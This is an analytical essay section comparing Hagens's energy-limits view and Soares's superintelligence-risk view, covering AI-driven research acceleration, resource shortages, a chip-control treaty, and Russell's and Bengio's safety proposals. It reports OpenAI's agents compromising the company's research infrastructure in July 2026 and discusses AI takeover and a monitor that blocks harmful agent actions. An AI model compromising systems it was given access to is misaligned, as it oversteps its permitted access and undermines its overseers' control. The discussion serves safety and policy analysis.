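In the same February commentary, Hagens discussed the kind of acceleration that most concerns alignment researchers. Amodei had written that AI already did most of Anthropic's coding, and Hagens remarked that a tool that helps build its successor follows "a different kind of curve" from most technologies. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI.

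Whether this keeps accelerating depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. It does if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Otherwise, each improvement takes longer than the last. Work that AI cannot do also limits the speedup. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster.

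OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed evidence published from inside a company. It reported that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

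OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that delivers a finished model to users.

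These figures clearly show that AI is taking over research work quickly. They are weaker evidence of how much faster AI itself is improving. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46 percent is not a share of all research. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would limit it. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November the company still described humans as central to AI development.

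Control is already a practical problem. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In September it wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

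### Where the two accelerations meet

Each kind of acceleration can feed the other. Better research makes AI cheaper to run, so businesses use more of it, and their payments finance the chips and power stations that further research needs. OpenAI recorded something like a rebound in its own computing. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, and the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week. Researchers offset about 85 percent of that drop by moving computing power to other models.

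Soares and Hagens would have different concerns about an AI that used little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so nothing in physics requires a superintelligence to have its own power station. A low-energy superintelligence would worry Soares just as much, since his argument concerns what it would want and be able to do. It would answer Hagens's complaints about the power and water that data centres use, but his main argument would still apply. As long as the system served its owners, they could use it to find more oil and sell more goods, and its low running cost would help it spread. If AI research stopped tomorrow, Soares would have much less to fear, but companies could still spend years fitting today's systems into mines, oilfields and factories.

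The two processes also differ in speed. World energy use grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 2010 and 2023. Even if AI doubled that rate, energy use would take about 25 years to double. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. A success rate can't keep doubling for long, and it doesn't measure danger. But if AI research becomes self-sustaining, people will probably face the consequences well before AI has greatly changed how fast they use up resources. If computing power or human judgement limits that research, the slower acceleration that Hagens describes will have time to cause damage.

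## What could stop the danger: physical limits or political agreement

In 2024 Hagens expected shortages of energy and other inputs to constrain AI before it could cause the worst harm, but he has since become less sure. Soares agrees that shortages could delay a superintelligence, but he thinks only governments can stop one.

### How Hagens changed his forecast

In July 2024, introducing a conversation with Schmachtenberger on The Great Simplification, Hagens said he thought energy and other limits would arrive before the outcomes Schmachtenberger was predicting, but that he deferred to him on the subject.

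Hagens was less confident by February 2025. In a commentary for The Great Simplification, he said he had underestimated AI and how soon people might lose the governance they need to deal with their other problems. He asked whether AI, or a few people using it, might stage a hostile takeover of the superorganism. He still thought fragile supply chains might prevent a takeover, and that forecasters pay too little attention to incompetence.

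Three months later, in May 2025, Hagens sounded more sceptical again. He said that if he was an expert in anything, it was in why superintelligence was unlikely to happen. He thought a financial or geopolitical crisis would come first, then added, "But I don't know."

By February 2026 Hagens was calling AI "almost up there with nuclear war" as a risk to society. He now thought AI was here to stay unless the Great Simplification arrived while companies were still trying to build it. On 4 March, talking with Tristan Harris on his podcast The Great Simplification, he admitted that he had either not understood or not believed Harris's warnings a couple of years earlier. Yet he also forecast an AI winter, when funding and progress dry up, within 18 months, then a moment later softened this to "a decent chance" in the next couple of years.

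His forecast for the economy as a whole has changed much less. The Great Simplification's *Growth Until Not…*, one of his earliest short commentaries, argued that modern society will keep growing, in ways that are not green, until it can't. In October 2026, "7 Ways Growth Ends" described ways growth could end, including war, social unrest, ecological damage and failures that spread through an interconnected economy. A November episode considered what happens after the energy surplus shrinks, when systems that grew by consuming it may have to conserve it to survive.

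### Shortages of metals, power and credit

Hagens told Harris that he had met several senior people at AI companies and liked them. They shared his concern for climate and biodiversity, but he found them "biophysically clueless". They talked as if AI would grow without copper, rare earths or tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. He expected even the chipmaker Nvidia's production plans to run into shortages of such materials.

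In his February commentary, Hagens gave more examples. Silver had passed $115 an ounce, which he said made it 40 percent of the cost of a solar panel, and projected copper supply fell far short of what future products would need. He also expected trouble with permits, grid capacity, fuel costs and local water supplies. When he interviewed Soares for The Great Simplification in November 2025, he said that Oracle, a software company that builds data centres, had debts of five times its equity and had based its revenue forecasts on an amount of electricity he thought unrealistic.

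Most of these constraints make AI more expensive without limiting how much of it can be built. The metals in an AI chip are worth a tiny fraction of its price, so the manufacturer can pay several times more for them and still make a profit. Makers of cheaper goods would be priced out sooner. Hagens made part of this point himself in February, when he said that AI was already outbidding other users for energy, water and industrial capacity.

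If AI companies can outbid other users, those users will feel a shortage first, which makes Hagens's AI winter less likely. But if a sudden interruption, such as a war, closed the main chip factories, AI companies could not quickly replace the lost chips at any price.

Hagens calls himself a "peak oil" guy, and the record of peak-oil forecasts is a reason for caution. Peak oil is the point when production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, until companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 it had passed the old record. In "The End of Cheap Oil" (1998), Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that world production of conventional oil would begin to fall within about ten years. Conventional production did level off in the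 mid-2000s, but total production kept rising, largely because of shale.

These forecasters were often right about the oilfields they studied, but they underestimated the oil that high prices and new techniques would make available from other sources. Hagens can answer that shale companies borrowed heavily and that their wells run down fast, so debt delayed the contraction, as his theory predicts. But if debt can delay it for decades, his theory gives little reason to expect it before superintelligence.

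### Efficiency, bubbles and a forced pause

In the November 2025 interview, Soares's main reply was that AI will not always need so much power. Training a leading system takes as much electricity as a city, he said, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb. Far more efficient methods must therefore be possible, and people or AI systems might find them suddenly. These would then run on the enormous data centres companies had built for the old methods. If AI matched the brain's 20 watts, a one-gigawatt data centre could power the equivalent of 50 million brains.

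The brain shows that such efficiency is possible in living tissue, but not that engineers will achieve it soon or on silicon chips. Past progress still supports Soares's general point, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to get the same performance from much less computing. They need plenty of computing power to test new methods, though, so a severe chip shortage would also slow the search for better algorithms.

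The time left for limits to take effect may be short. *AI 2027* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Soares recommended the group to Hagens's audience, though he said he did not agree with all its predictions. Hagens's 18-month window for an AI winter ends in September 2027, so his forecast and the scenario can be checked at about the same time. Connor Leahy said on The Great Simplification (2025) that superintelligence could follow within a year, and perhaps within weeks, once AI reaches human level. Copper mines take many years to open, but a shortage that develops over a decade would come too late to prevent such a rapid advance.

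Hagens also asked Soares whether a financial crash could end the AI boom. Soares answered that a technology can be "both in a bubble and real at the same time". The dot-com crash ruined many companies around 2000 but did not stop the internet. Hagens told Harris in March that he expected the American government to rescue its leading AI companies with more debt, because it was competing with China. If he is right, a crash might not bring the AI winter he expects.

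Soares would happily accept a pause caused by collapse. He thought a slump might give governments a chance to act, since many people already consider AI development reckless. But a slump would also leave governments with less money and more quarrels, and Hagens said in February 2025 that people have not historically behaved well when they ran into limits and conflict. A collapse could therefore delay superintelligence while making an agreement to prevent it harder to reach.

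### Why governments don't stop

Hagens and Soares both want international limits on AI, but they disagree about the obstacles to them. Hagens said in February 2026 that governing AI would require "treaty level coordination", and Soares has never proposed that the United States stop alone.

Hagens sees the evolved drive for power, and the race dynamic that comes with it, as the obstacle to an agreement to stop. He told Soares that if he ran an AI company and understood the danger, he would shut it down if he knew everyone else would do the same, but he could never be sure of that. Soares agreed that this described company heads. He thought politicians were in a different position, because they have the power to stop everyone and mostly don't know that people building AI consider extinction a serious possibility. He said no politician tells voters that the government is going ahead despite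 a 10 percent chance of killing them. Hagens replied that no politician would say so in public even if it were true.

A little game theory shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a government is deciding whether to stop when it can't be certain that its rival will. Let G be how much better off it would be if both stopped than if it raced on alone, and let L be how much it would lose by stopping while the rival raced on, compared with both racing. Stopping is the better choice if

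chance that the rival stops > L ÷ (L + G)

If L is 3 and G is 1, the government needs to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will stop. If it expects to win the race and prefers winning to a joint halt, G is negative and no assurance will persuade it to stop. But if it believes that any superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, G becomes very large and L almost disappears, so even a small chance that the rival will stop is enough reason to stop.

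Soares wants to change what leaders believe about G and L, while Hagens doubts that leaders can trust each other, which concerns the chance on the left. Understanding the danger would make trust less necessary, but only for leaders who came to share Soares's near-certainty. A leader who thought there was a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of dominating the world might still choose to race.

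Soares's experience in Washington supports both explanations. His conversations there went better than he expected, which suggests that ignorance is part of the problem. But he also found that many worried politicians kept quiet because they feared sounding strange or angering technology lobbyists, so incentives matter too. Dangerous incidents may move politicians more than arguments do. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, a 2026 discussion from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects a series of such incidents with calls for the American government to help control the speed of AI development, though those calls fall well short of a worldwide halt.

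### The treaty Soares and Yudkowsky propose

Their treaty would work mainly by controlling chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and the large data centres that use them are hard to hide because they draw so much power. Soares argues that this makes AI easier to monitor than uranium enrichment, since people can dig uranium out of the ground. Inspectors would track the chips and check that their owners were running existing AI systems, not training more powerful ones. The draft published alongside the book bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, a level that leading models passed years ago by most estimates. It also requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

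Soares's light-bulb argument is a problem for this plan. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, in ten years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes about 10^27 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which is much harder to police because a researcher can do some of it with a notebook. Soares concedes that it would be hard to hold off superintelligence forever. The treaty is a way to delay it, and the delay would be shorter if the research continued in secret.

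He compares the treaty to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries accept without feeling that they live under a world government. But that treaty let five countries keep the weapons they already had, while a halt to superintelligence would require the countries leading in AI to give up the most. Companies would also lose the large sums they can earn from each more capable system, whereas nobody profits from a nuclear war.

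Nuclear power, which Soares also mentioned, may be a better precedent. Several countries gave up or restricted this useful and profitable technology, and he thinks they were probably wrong to. This shows that countries do not always put growth first. But they kept using plenty of energy from other sources, so Hagens could fairly say that they gave up a technology without giving up growth.

If no treaty is possible, Soares said, countries that fear for their survival could spy on and sabotage each other's projects. He pointed out that the United States had used a computer virus and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. Hagens found this more plausible than a treaty, because powerful countries such as Russia have no leading AI company to protect. It would also be much more dangerous, since the targets would include countries with nuclear weapons.

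### Proof of safety and Scientist AI

Russell wants governments to require developers to show, before releasing a powerful system, that it will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He compares this with nuclear power, where the operator must convince a regulator before starting the reactor that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Schmachtenberger made a similar demand in July 2024, citing the lead that companies put into petrol long before the law addressed the damage. He argued that when a harm is irreversible, regulating after it happens is too late.

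Nobody can yet give such a proof for systems as poorly understood as today's, so a strict version of Russell's rule would block the release of the most powerful ones. He sees this as a reason to build AI differently rather than relax the rule. A rule that covers only release would still not prevent a system from doing harm inside the company training it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they compromised the company's research infrastructure.

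Bengio is trying to develop a different way of building AI, called Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. To guard against a dangerous agent, the system would estimate the probability that each action the agent proposed would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Scientist AI would have no reason to deceive anyone if its training did produce a system without goals.

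Gwern Branwen made the usual objection before Bengio proposed Scientist AI. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), Branwen argued that systems that act will beat systems that only answer, because customers want work done and because an agent can choose what to study and which experiments to run. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio's design might make a safe system possible, but it would not stop a competitor from building an unsafe one, so he too relies on governments to do that.

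### Restraint for now or for good

Soares describes himself as a technological optimist. He told Hagens that he would lean towards accepting AI slightly more advanced than today's if development could stop there, and that he trusts people to learn from any mistake that doesn't kill them all. He compares the present race to driving off a cliff to reach gold at the bottom, and he wants to stop the car and find another way down to the gold.

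Hagens is not sure that the benefits of AI are worth having. In February 2026 he said he wished AI had never happened in his time, and that he dreamed of a country of ecologists instead of Amodei's "country of geniuses". He cared less about whether AI could raise GDP than about how people define success, which he wanted them to do within ecological, psychological and institutional limits. He took up Schmachtenberger's point that every tradition's idea of wisdom includes restraint.

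Hagens and Soares could therefore sign the same treaty and want different things from it. The Soares–Yudkowsky treaty would let companies keep running existing AI, including in mines and oilfields, so it would not address most of Hagens's objections. If researchers then learned to control a superintelligence, Soares would want to build one. Hagens would still ask what it was for, and he would have reason to oppose it if the purpose were growth of 10 to 20 percent a year.

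### Does the metacrisis view help anyone decide what to do?

A common criticism of the metacrisis idea is that it makes everything a precondition for everything else. If AI is safe only once institutions are sound, and institutions are sound only once people change their values and their use of energy, nobody knows where to begin. Some of Hagens's remarks support this criticism. In March 2026 he said his subject has no discrete path or answer, and that people don't need to know exactly what to do as long as they move in the right direction. In February 2025 he asked how to divide effort between propping up present systems, preparing for them to bend without breaking, and starting better ones, but did not suggest a division.

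The best reply is that a view of the whole can show which partial solutions will fail. It gives a reason to doubt that more efficient data centres will save energy without a limit on total use, or that a company will keep its safety promises when it faces competition. It can also identify work that helps with several problems at once. For example, if rival countries used inspectors to verify each other's promises about AI, they would gain experience they could use in agreements on weapons or emissions.

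This answers the charge of uselessness, but it doesn't justify waiting for deeper reform. Governments protected the ozone layer without first changing what drives the economy. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, governments have far less time to act on AI than they would need to rebuild their institutions. Hagens does not call for waiting. In February 2026 he asked which specific levers could slow the deployment of AI "without pretending we can freeze the world".
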